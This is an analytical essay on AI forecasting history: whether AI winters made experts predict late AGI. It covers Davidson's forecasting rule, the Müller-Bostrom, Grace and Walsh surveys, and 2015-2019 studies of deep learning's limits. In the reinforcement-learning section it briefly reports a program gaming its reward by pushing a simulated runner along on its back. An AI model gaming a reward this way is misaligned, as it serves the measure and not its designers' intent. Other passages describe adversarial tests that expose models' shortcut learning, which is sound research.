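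This also limits what we can conclude from a common observation about AI predictions. Müller and Bostrom cite Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) for the finding that such predictions are often inaccurate, and add that they tend to cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when they are made. That pattern may hold only for people who like publishing predictions. If it held for all researchers, it would count against the winter hypothesis, because people who had learned from failure should expect a longer wait than their predecessors did.

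### A rule for counting failed years

Davidson uses a model to estimate how much decades of failure should lengthen a forecast. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI research each year and that AGI has not arrived. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. In the simplest version of the model, each calendar year has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and every year without it is evidence that the chance is low.

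The forecaster first chooses *p*, the probability that the first year of research succeeds. If *p* is 1/300, she behaves as though she had seen one success and 299 failures before research began. After 64 real failures, from 1956 to 2020, the chance that the next year succeeds is 1/364, so the chance that it fails is 363/364. If it does fail, the chance that the following year also fails is 364/365, and so on. Multiplying the fractions for the 16 years to 2036 cancels everything except 363/379, the chance of no AGI by then. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%.

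In general, after *n* failed years, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

m / (β + n + m), where β = 1/p − 1

The table applies this to the 16 years to 2036. Davidson gives the figures after 64 failures for 1/1000, 1/300, 1/100 and 1/2, and the others are calculated from his rule.

| Chance given to the first year | Next 16 years, with no failures yet | Next 16 years, after 64 failures |
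|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| 1/21 | 44% | 16% |
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |

Past failure makes little difference to someone who was doubtful from the start. A forecaster who put the first-year chance of AGI at 1/300 would have given an 82% probability to 64 years without it. One who started at 1/2 would have given that only a 1.5% probability, and has to revise drastically. The row for 1/21 represents a forecaster who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years, which is roughly what the field's early optimists hoped for. The failures should reduce that probability by almost two thirds.

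Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is mainly evidence against being confident in very short timelines. That failure alone can't bring someone with a moderate starting view down to a 1% chance of AGI by 2036, so anyone who gave that estimate must have thought AGI was extremely hard to begin with.

Most of the dispute is then about the starting value. Davidson prefers a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and admits that his arguments for it are fairly weak. One uses 11 ambitious technical and scientific efforts that succeeded, in a median time of 75 years. Another uses well-known mathematical conjectures, which have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. AGI may be much harder than either. Still, a researcher in 1990 or 2006 could have arrived at such figures, which imply long forecasts, without thinking about AI winters.

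Under this rule, the expected wait, meaning the time until the chance reaches 50%, is β + *n* years, so every failed year adds one year to it. Good's guesses happen to fit this, since his expected wait grew by eight years between 1962 and 1970. Counting from 1956, a forecaster in 2011 who used only this rule would have expected a wait of at least 55 years, however hopeful she had been originally. The conference participants who answered 2050 expected a wait of only 39 years. The machine-learning researchers of 2016 expected 45 years, which was also shorter than the rule allows.

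So those researchers must have given some weight to signs of progress, which the rule deliberately ignores, rather than just projecting the record of failure into the future. They may still have given these signs too little weight, but we can't tell from the count of failed years.

### Objections to counting years

An obvious objection is that the years should not all count equally, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957 and failing to do so taught researchers almost nothing. Davidson replies that a forecaster can start counting later. If she starts in 2000, when enough computing power first became affordable, a first-year chance of 1/100 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 8.9%. He also tries models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. When he keeps the chance of success in the first century the same, his central estimate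 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred.

Knowing what is still missing can matter far more to a forecast than the number of failed years. In one of Davidson's examples, researchers have worked on each of several unrelated problems since 1956, and the forecaster gave each problem a 1/2 chance of being solved in the first year. If one problem is left in 2020, the chance of solving it by 2036 is 20%. If two are left, the chance of solving both is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%. An expert who believed in 2006 that AI still lacked common sense, vision and language, and that progress on one would not help with the others, could reasonably have made a very long forecast. But her forecast would have been much too long if a single method could make progress on all three.

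Davidson's central estimate for 2036 also depends on whether trials are measured by time or by effort. It rises from 4% to 8% when he counts each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as a trial, and to about 15% when he uses increases in computing power instead. Both quantities were growing fast, so the coming years contained many trials. Less research means fewer attempts, so on this way of counting an AI winter is weak evidence about AGI, and forecasters should not have given the winters special weight.

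Some people could justify a stronger reaction to failure. Davidson's rule has another setting for how firmly the forecaster holds her starting view. Someone who thinks AGI is either quite easy or enormously hard should change her mind quickly when the easy possibility fails. With the most extreme setting Davidson tried, a starting chance of 1/100 per year gives a 2% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 8.9% on the standard setting. He considers this too large a reaction, because 50 failed years would cut the yearly chance from 1/100 to 1/600. But several of AI's founders had thought that intelligence might rest on a few simple principles. Such a large revision would have been reasonable for someone who had shared that belief and saw no middle possibility.

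The failures also discredited particular methods and the judgment of the people who had trusted them, which a count of years leaves out. After 1990 a sensible researcher would have doubted any claim that hand-written rules would soon lead to AGI, and would have given less weight to expert confidence in general, since Simon and Minsky had been confident and wrong. Neither lesson applied with the same force to Moravec's argument. The early programs had run on computers far less powerful than the brain, so he would have predicted their failure. Some researchers rejected his forecasts because ideas were missing, which was a serious argument. Others rejected them because earlier optimists had been wrong, even though the failures had not tested his method.

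## 2012 to 2016: deep learning succeeds and expert forecasts stay long

Moravec's supporters had claimed that old ideas would start to work once computers were powerful enough, and in 2012 they got their first strong evidence. Three researchers at the University of Toronto used graphics chips to train AlexNet, a neural network, on more than a million labelled photographs, far more data than earlier groups had. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs have to name the objects in pictures, with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, the best error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%, and the pace surprised AI experts.

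In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Go has far too many possible sequences of moves for search alone, so AlphaGo used neural networks to choose which moves its search examined and to estimate who was winning. Learning could therefore handle the combinatorial explosion, which Lighthill had blamed for AI's disappointments, at least in a game with fixed rules. But AlphaGo needed a lot of practice, and Grace and colleagues thought it had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee's whole life.

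How much these results should have shortened an AGI forecast depended on what else the forecaster thought was missing. An expert who believed that vision, language and common sense were unrelated problems could regard vision as nearly solved. In Davidson's example of unrelated problems, going from three unsolved to two raises the chance of finishing by 2036 from 0.8% to 4%, so this expert's forecast would still be long. An expert who suspected that AlexNet's method would work on all three should have shortened her forecast much more. By 2016 there was some reason to suspect this, because the same family of methods had succeeded at image recognition, speech recognition and Go.

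### The surveys

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups between late 2012 and mid-2013, just after AlexNet's victory. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. The survey used the weaker definition of HLMI, a machine that can do most professions about as well as a typical person. Assuming no major disruption to science, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

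About 40% of respondents included artificial neural networks among the approaches they thought would contribute most to HLMI. More chose cognitive science, and almost a third chose methods that nobody yet knew. So AlexNet had not persuaded most of them that neural networks would be a main route to HLMI, and many still thought something essential was missing.

People who consider the subject silly may not answer a questionnaire about it. Dreyfus refused to because he thought that talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to be sure.

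Grace and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by leaving the subject of their survey out of the invitation. They wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two leading machine learning venues, and 352 of them (21%) replied in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo's victory. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45.

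Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that Müller and Bostrom's largest group of respondents came from the AGI conferences, whose participants were predisposed to expect HLMI early. He used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to survey authors from two general AI conferences, robotics experts, and readers of the news website The Conversation.

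| Survey | Date | Respondents | What HLMI had to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors only | 2013 | 29 | The same | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, machine-learning authors | 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Walsh, AI authors | 2017 | 200 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
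| Walsh, robotics experts | 2017 | 101 | The same | 2065 |
| Walsh, readers of a news website | 2017 | 548 | The same | 2039 |

The experts' dates moved later while deep learning was succeeding. Katja Grace, who compiled AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), found this surprising, though less so because her team had made the definition of HLMI stricter. The stricter definition can't explain Walsh's result, because he used the old one and his AI authors still gave a date 11 years later than the most-cited authors had given in 2013.

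The surveys reached different people, so they don't show that experts became more pessimistic as the evidence improved. The group of most-cited authors was also very small. Walsh's respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and he estimated the medians by interpolating between the two, so 2061 is less exact than it looks. Nobody asked the same people the same question before and after AlexNet or AlphaGo, so these surveys can't show whether either one changed anyone's forecast.

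### Public statements

Official bodies were at least as cautious as the survey respondents. In September 2016, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100) published its first expert panel report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) wrote that nobody had developed machines with long-term goals of their own or was likely to in the near future. They saw no imminent threat to humanity.

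The White House report followed in October. It defined "General AI" as a system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It said such a system was at least decades away, which the National Science and Technology Council presented as the consensus of private-sector experts. The covering letter called General AI "very unlikely" in the next 20 years.

The White House report's claim that General AI was very unlikely by 2036 was bolder than the surveys supported. General AI, as the report defined it, would not have to do manual work or cost less than a human worker, so it should arrive before HLMI as defined in the 2016 survey. Yet respondents to that survey gave even HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave their survey's version of HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, only four years after the White House's period ended.

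The report is also the clearest case from these years of a long forecast explicitly justified by past failures. In a footnote, the council cited a "long history of excessive optimism about AI", with Simon's prediction about chess and the early hopes for machine translation as examples. It added that people are wrong to extrapolate from success at one task to much broader abilities. This was good advice about any single success, but less convincing when one family of methods had produced several. The council argued that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, but by 2016 deep learning had made that doubtful.

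Officials may also have sounded confident because they were answering public fears about superintelligence. They concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. Walsh was also concerned about public expectations. He ended his paper by recalling that AI funding had suffered "winters" when those expectations did not match progress, and he wanted researchers to manage them better this time. The memory of the winters clearly affected what he thought researchers should tell the public, but that doesn't show it affected the dates his respondents gave.

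In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, had AAAI poll 193 of its Fellows, who have usually contributed to the field for at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and argued that few experts saw AI as a threat.

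Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that his results were entirely consistent with the earlier survey. Most of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors had put even a 50% chance of HLMI more than 25 years away, so they would have had to answer "more than 25 years" for superintelligence too. Russell had chosen that answer and was worried all the same. It covers everything from 2042 to the distant future, so the poll gives little information about how long the Fellows' timelines were.

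Some of the people most worried about AI had long timelines too. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Etzioni was attacking, thought the median answers in his own survey put too little probability on late dates. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two writers who wanted more research on the risks said they both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. None of these people had much reason to protect the field from charges of hype, and an early date would have made their warnings more urgent. Their long timelines suggest that someone could reach a long forecast in those years from the evidence alone. But they also knew the history of failed predictions, so they may have made the same mistake as the researchers, if it was one.

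### Were veterans more pessimistic?

If living through a winter made people pessimistic, senior researchers should have given later dates than newcomers. Grace and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each respondent's forecast on seniority, measured by years since starting a PhD, along with citations, gender, region and the wording of the question. The coefficient on seniority was 0.097, with a standard error of 0.131 and a p-value of 0.47. If seniority made no difference, a result at least this far from zero would turn up about half the time.

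Seniority was standardized, so on the usual method the coefficient describes a difference of one standard deviation. Since e^0.097 is about 1.10, a researcher who was more senior by that much gave a forecast about 10% longer, 44 years instead of 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15% shorter to 42% longer, or from 34 to 57 years. The data therefore rule out a doubling of the forecast, but not a smaller effect that would still matter.

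Very few respondents can have been veterans of an AI winter. The median career was six years, so the typical respondent had started in about 2010. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field and non-respondents 11.1, so the survey somewhat underrepresented more experienced researchers. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, argues that the winter of the 1970s never happened and that the real one was a two-decade slump that began in the late 1980s. If so, a fair number of respondents may have started their careers near the end of the slump, but most still started after it.

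The regression is therefore a weak test of how living through a winter affects people's forecasts. But most of the people who made the long forecasts of 2016 had careers too short to include a winter, so their own memories of one can't have been the main cause.

Müller and Bostrom's limited data are consistent with this. Müller and Bostrom described the most-cited authors as senior and older than the average academic, so of the four groups, these authors were the most likely to have worked through the second winter. Their median forecast was 2050, the same as that of the Greek association's members and close to the philosophy conference participants' 2048. The AGI researchers' median was 2040, but their choice to work on AGI explains their optimism more simply than a lack of bad memories does.

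### Memory at second hand

Defenders of the winter hypothesis can reply that young researchers learned caution from their teachers and textbooks. The history was easy to find. AI100's *A Short History of AI*, an appendix to the Stanford report, describes how interest and funding dried up in the 1980s because the field had no significant practical successes. *AI history*, a set of notes for Stanford's AI course CS221, also covers the field's past. But not everyone thought the lesson had been learned. Faggella (2015) chose the title *AI is So Hot, We’ve Forgotten All About the AI Winter*.

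Some evidence also suggests that researchers were more alert to overclaiming than to excessive caution. The 2016 survey included a question about the most important misunderstandings behind people's worries about future AI. Of the 74 respondents who described one, 13 said that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress, and only two said that people overestimate it. But the question was about other people's fears, and most researchers who disagreed with those fears would naturally call them premature.

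If experts had inherited caution from the AI winters, it would show up only when their forecasts were compared with those of informed outsiders. Walsh's readers, 85% of whom had at least a first degree, come closest to that group. Their median date for HLMI was 2039, more than two decades before the experts' dates, which is what inherited caution would produce.

Ordinary expertise would also produce a difference like this. Walsh listed manipulation, common-sense reasoning and understanding of language as fundamental areas where machines still struggled, and his experts knew far more about these than his readers did. The readers had also just finished an article about a program that beat top poker players and about which jobs machines might take over, which could easily have shortened their forecasts. The 22-year difference may therefore reflect the experts' knowledge, the article's influence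 on the readers, or pessimism the experts had inherited.

### Asia and North America

Forecasts differed much more by region than by seniority. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. The difference between China and the United States was similar, with medians of 28 and 76 years.

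The AI winters could explain the gap between Asian and North American forecasts only if people absorbed the memory of them as undergraduates and not much afterwards. Many of the Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia by 2016, so they shared supervisors and colleagues with the North Americans. Their earlier education may have differed, though. The funding crises and the collapse of the expert-systems industry hit Britain and the United States, while China had no comparable AI boom, so someone who studied in Beijing might not have heard about the winters as American students did.

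The European forecasts don't fit the hypothesis well either. In the regression, which controls for the other factors, Europeans gave forecasts about 1.7 times as long as Asians did, and North Americans about 2.9 times as long. But the first winter was harsher in Britain, and many American researchers barely noticed it. The United States did suffer more in the second winter, so it's unclear which region should have longer forecasts if the hypothesis is true.

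The regional gap also varied a great deal with the job that machines were to take over:

| Median years until machines can do the job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
| All occupations | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |

North Americans and Asians gave almost the same forecast for when machines would replace truck drivers, so the North Americans were not pessimistic about AI in general. The AI winters could explain the large gap on full automation if they taught people to distrust grand claims about thinking machines but not claims about trucks. That doesn't explain why North Americans expected machines to take twice as long as Asians did to replace a sales assistant.

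The regions differ in many other ways that might affect a forecast. People who grew up in a fast-changing economy may expect faster change everywhere, and attitudes to technology or habits of answering surveys may differ. These explanations are guesses, as is the one based on AI winters, since Grace and colleagues did not ask respondents what they knew or felt about the winters.

### How the wording changed the answers

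The largest differences in the 2016 survey came from its wording. Respondents put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, 45 years away, but they put full automation of labor 122 years away. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation cannot come later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have had similar views on average.

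Those two figures come from a calculation in several steps. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. The plain medians of the answers, which AI Impacts published, show the same inconsistency. One half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years:

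| Target | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |
| Machines can replace AI researchers | 50 | 1% |
| Full automation of labor | 90 | 0.01% |

By these figures, machines would be able to do every task ten years before they could do the job of an AI researcher. For the 20-year period, the estimates for the two nearly equivalent targets differ by a factor of a thousand.

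The order of the questions may explain part of this. People who received the version about occupations began by estimating when four particular jobs would be automated. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, and gave a median of 100 years for it. The question about full automation came last. Thinking about such a difficult job just beforehand probably made their answers to it later. Even so, their median for full automation was 90 years, ten years earlier than their median for that one occupation, which full automation would include.

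Respondents also put HLMI further away when asked for probabilities instead of years. Those asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving said 40 years from now, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. The same thing happened for most of the narrower tasks, and psychologists had seen it in other forecasts. Nobody knew which version gave more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues averaged them.

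These results make it hard to treat the long forecasts as a fixed belief. If AI researchers had anchored on a remembered failure or on an agreed date around 2060, a change of wording should not have moved their answers by decades. Many of them may have had no settled view and worked out an answer from whatever the question brought to mind. They also agreed with each other less than they believed. More than half thought that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, even though individual forecasts varied enormously.

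But it would go too far to say that respondents invented their answers on the spot. Only a third said that they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive, and 39% said a lot or a great deal. A person without a definite date in mind can also have a general feeling that AGI is far off, and the winters could have contributed to that feeling. The survey could not detect it, because it would push answers later in every version of the question.

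### They had noticed the acceleration

Under the winter hypothesis, researchers also failed to extend the trends in deep learning. They knew that progress had sped up. When asked to compare the two halves of their careers, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half, and only 10% said it had been faster in the first. For a respondent with a career of median length, the second half began in about 2013, so it covered most of the years between AlexNet and AlphaGo. Respondents also expected machines to reach most of the survey's 32 narrower milestones within ten years.

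They thought that hardware mattered a great deal, too. Some respondents read that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 over the past decade, then estimated how much less progress they would have expected if it had fallen only by a factor of five. Their median answer was 50% less. Respondents also thought that halving the progress in algorithms would have halved the gains. So the typical respondent already accepted much of Moravec's premise that computing power drives AI, but not his early dates.

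Whether extrapolation leads to an early date depends on which trend a person extends. The economist Robin Hanson had asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level ability since they joined it, and their answers implied much longer timelines than asking directly for a date did. Grace and colleagues included a version of his question in their survey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher thinks her area has covered 10% of the distance in six years. At a constant rate, it needs another 54 years. If the rate instead doubles every six years, the area covers 20% in the next six years and 40% in the six after that, and reaches human level in about fourteen years. Six years of experience is too short to show which trend will continue.

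## 2015 to 2019: experiments that showed the limits of deep learning

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers described many cases in which networks with excellent test scores failed at things people find easy. Forecasters who distrusted trends could look at these failures instead, and they were the best case for long timelines available at the time. Most were published after the 2016 survey, so they can't explain its answers, but they help show whether someone who still expected a long wait in 2018 or 2019 had good reasons.

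### A command that a child could follow

Someone who learns a new verb, say "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether neural networks could do the same. They wrote a miniature language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each of which stands for exactly one sequence of actions. Given "jump opposite left and walk thrice", a network had to output "turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk".

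They used recurrent networks, the kind that then led the field in machine translation. One half of such a system reads the command word by word and turns it into a list of numbers, and the other half turns that list into actions. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions, differing in size and design, and tested them in several ways:

| What was new in the test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the particular combination of familiar phrases | 99.8% |
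| "Turn left" inside longer commands | 90.3% |
| Longer sequences of actions than in training | 20.8% |
| "Jump" inside longer commands | 1.2% |

In the last of these tests, the network saw "jump" on its own about 10,000 times in training, but never as part of a longer command. It also saw the other verbs in every kind of command, so its training included examples like these:

- walk → WALK
- walk twice → WALK WALK
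- run → RUN
- run twice → RUN RUN
- jump → JUMP

A child would conclude that "twice" means doing the thing just mentioned two times:

actions(*x* twice) = actions(*x*) actions(*x*)

Replacing *x* with "jump" in "*x* twice" gives JUMP JUMP. But in a typical run, the version that performed best overall got "jump twice" wrong and only two of the new "jump" commands right.

The network probably failed to apply the pattern it had learned from "run twice" to "jump" because it did not represent "jump" and "run" as similar words. On a scale where 1 means that two commands have the same internal pattern, "run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk", but the closest match for "jump" scored only 0.15. The network did better with "turn left" because it had been trained on other commands, such as "walk left", that included left turns in longer sequences.

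Lake and Baroni accepted that one isolated word might be too little to learn from, so they added some longer "jump" commands to the training. Adding eight raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38%, and adding 32 raised it to 88%. The networks could generalize, but they needed many examples where a person would probably need none. Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules, and that this probably helped explain why they needed so much data.

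Later work weakened this result but did not overturn it. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports that well-tuned networks with attention, a mechanism for drawing on individual words of the input, generalized to some degree on SCAN. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that another type of network also did better, but that its mistakes followed no pattern, so it had probably not learned the rules either.

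### High scores for the wrong reasons

Machines seemed close to human level on language tests. On a popular test of reading comprehension, the best system scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2%. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, checked what such scores meant by adding one irrelevant sentence to each passage. One passage said that John Elway had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and a system correctly named him as the 38-year-old. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the same system answered "Jeff Dean".

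In their main test, Jia and Liang tried up to five such sentences on each question and kept the one that produced the worst answer. The average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores also fell, partly because more attempts create more chances for a mistake. With a single sentence chosen at random, people's score fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%, while the sixteen systems' average fell to about 47%.

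Another standard task is to judge whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks were using a shortcut, answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. In the usual training examples, 2,158 cases supported this shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from sentences for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. BERT, a Google language model trained on a huge amount of text, scored 84% on the ordinary test but 0% on pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

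BERT's most impressive result looked even worse on inspection. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a task in which a system reads a claim and a reason, then picks the assumption that connects them. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT got up to 77% of these right, only three points below people with no training in the task.

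Niven and Kao then hid the claim and the reason, which should have made the task impossible. BERT still reached 71%, because words such as "not" appeared more often in the correct assumptions. To remove this clue, they added a copy of each question with the claim reversed, so that the other assumption became correct. BERT's best score fell to 53%, barely better than guessing. They concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension".

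Researchers had known since at least 2014 that image classifiers had a different weakness. A network could name a different object after a change to the picture that was too small for a person to see. Jia and Liang contrasted these networks, which reacted to irrelevant differences, with reading systems, which ignored important ones. In both cases, the usual scores were a poor measure of what the networks had learned. A forecaster who had shortened her timeline because machines were approaching human scores had reason to reverse part of that change.

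### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Combined with deep networks, this method had helped to produce AlphaGo, and it looked more like a route to AGI than labelling photographs did. Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google Brain, agreed that it was among the closest things to AGI, but his *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) collected the failures that people usually don't see in successful demonstrations.

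The programs needed far more practice than people do. One of the best took 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, per game to match typical human scores on a set of Atari video games that most people pick up in a few minutes. But the figures could also support optimism. A well-known DeepMind program from 2015 had not reached that level after 200 million frames, so the practice required had fallen by a factor of more than ten in about two years.

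Even with enough practice, success depended on luck. Irpan trained a program ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights. Three runs failed. Programs also earned reward in ways nobody had intended. One program, meant to make a simulated two-legged creature run, pushed it along on its back instead, apparently because an early accident had earned some reward and the program kept building on it.

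Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how unreliable published results might be. They ran one algorithm ten times on one task, changing only the random seed, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The averages differed so much (p = 0.0016) that a reader would have taken them for the results of different algorithms. Five runs were normal or even generous at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that none of the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used more. But there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and Irpan concluded that careful selection could produce such a gap. The experiment therefore shows that five runs can mislead badly, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

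Results also depended on the code. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of the same algorithm on the same task, with the same size of network, and got average scores of about 1,939, 834 and 205. Some of the field's apparent progress could have come from such differences in code.

Irpan's caution came from experiments of the previous few years. He had expected to reproduce one published method in two or three weeks, but it took him six. He wrote that newcomers always underestimated the difficulties until they had failed often enough to become realistic. This caution is a reason for long forecasts that doesn't depend on the memory of AI winters.

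### The general arguments

Several researchers argued that these failures had a common cause. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, wrote that people learn quickly because they build models of how the world works. Children already know something about objects and other people's goals, and they can combine familiar parts into new ideas. The networks mostly learned patterns from large amounts of data. This difference would explain both the 83 hours of Atari practice and the failure with "jump twice".

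In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, listed ten problems with deep learning. They included the need for huge amounts of data, poor transfer to new situations, trouble telling causes from correlations, and answers that nobody could fully trust. He thought researchers should keep using deep learning but would have to add other techniques to reach AGI.

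Marcus also warned that exaggerated claims could bring on another AI winter, and mentioned the Lighthill report. So he had the winters in mind, but his technical argument was not based on them. He had been making a similar case about neural networks since the late 1990s, continuing a debate that the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn began in 1988. They held that networks learn associations and can't apply rules to arbitrary words, which is close to what Lake and Baroni found thirty years later.

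François Chollet, an engineer at Google, made the most general version of this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how skilled it is at a particular task. Developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a program that beats everyone at Go may have very little intelligence in his sense. He argued that a fair test should use unfamiliar tasks and allow only a few examples. Chollet designed such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

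This distinction was a reason to discount much of the evidence for short timelines. If AGI requires efficient learning, ten more games won by ten specially trained programs would be weak evidence of how close it was. But sceptics could also take too much reassurance from this argument, because they could always attribute a new success to the amount of training.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and one of the contributors to Stanford's 2016 report, went further than the others by publishing dates. He repeats them in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He thought a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog would not appear before 2048, and one that understood its own existence, or understood people as well as a six-year-old does, would not appear before 2050. He also expected that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over.

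### The hidden premise about scale

None of these experiments measured the distance to AGI. To get from them to a long timeline, a forecaster needed an argument with several steps:

1. Deep networks fail at some ability, such as applying a rule to a new word.
2. AGI requires that ability.
3. Much larger networks of the same kind, with much more data, would still fail.
4. Finding a method that works will take decades.

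The experiments established the first step, and few people disputed the second. The argument depended heavily on the third step, but people rarely stated it. Irpan was an exception, writing that he was "skeptical that hardware will fix everything", although he expected hardware to matter a lot. He knew people who thought that scaling it up was the most influential thing anyone could do for AI. The fourth step was as uncertain as it had been in 1965, when Dreyfus's critique left open how soon better methods would arrive.

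A forecaster's confidence in the third step could change her timeline a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gave AGI within twenty years a 5% chance if scale would not remove the failures and a 50% chance if it would. Her overall estimate would be about 7% if she was 95% sure that scale would not remove them, and about 19% if she was 70% sure. A forecaster would have needed something like the higher level of confidence to call General AI within 20 years "very unlikely," as the White House did.

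By 2019 nobody had tested the premise properly. Lake and Baroni varied the size of their networks, and one of the smaller ones did best on long commands. But the range of sizes was narrow, and by a rough count even their largest networks had about five million adjustable weights, compared with about 110 million in the smaller version of BERT.

Some results supported the premise. When Henderson and colleagues gave one algorithm a larger network, its score on a simulated hopping task fell from 2,790 to 61, though they noted that a larger network might also need other settings changed. Niven and Kao found that the larger version of BERT beat the smaller one on the original argument test, but it succeeded by exploiting accidental clues, so scale could evidently raise a score without adding any understanding.

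The HANS results, by contrast, suggested that the main fault lay in the training data, which developers could improve. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT did less badly overall than three models trained on far less data, and they could not rule out that the extra data was the reason. When they added 30,000 new examples to the training data to show when the shortcut fails, equal to about 8% of the original set, most of the models did very well on HANS without any change of design.

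Other researchers had begun to measure scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as computing power, data or model size grows. They measured average error on ordinary examples, but the critics had complained that networks with a low average error still failed on unusual ones. Testing whether larger scale would fix those failures would have required training networks hundreds or thousands of times larger and then giving them tasks like SCAN and HANS.

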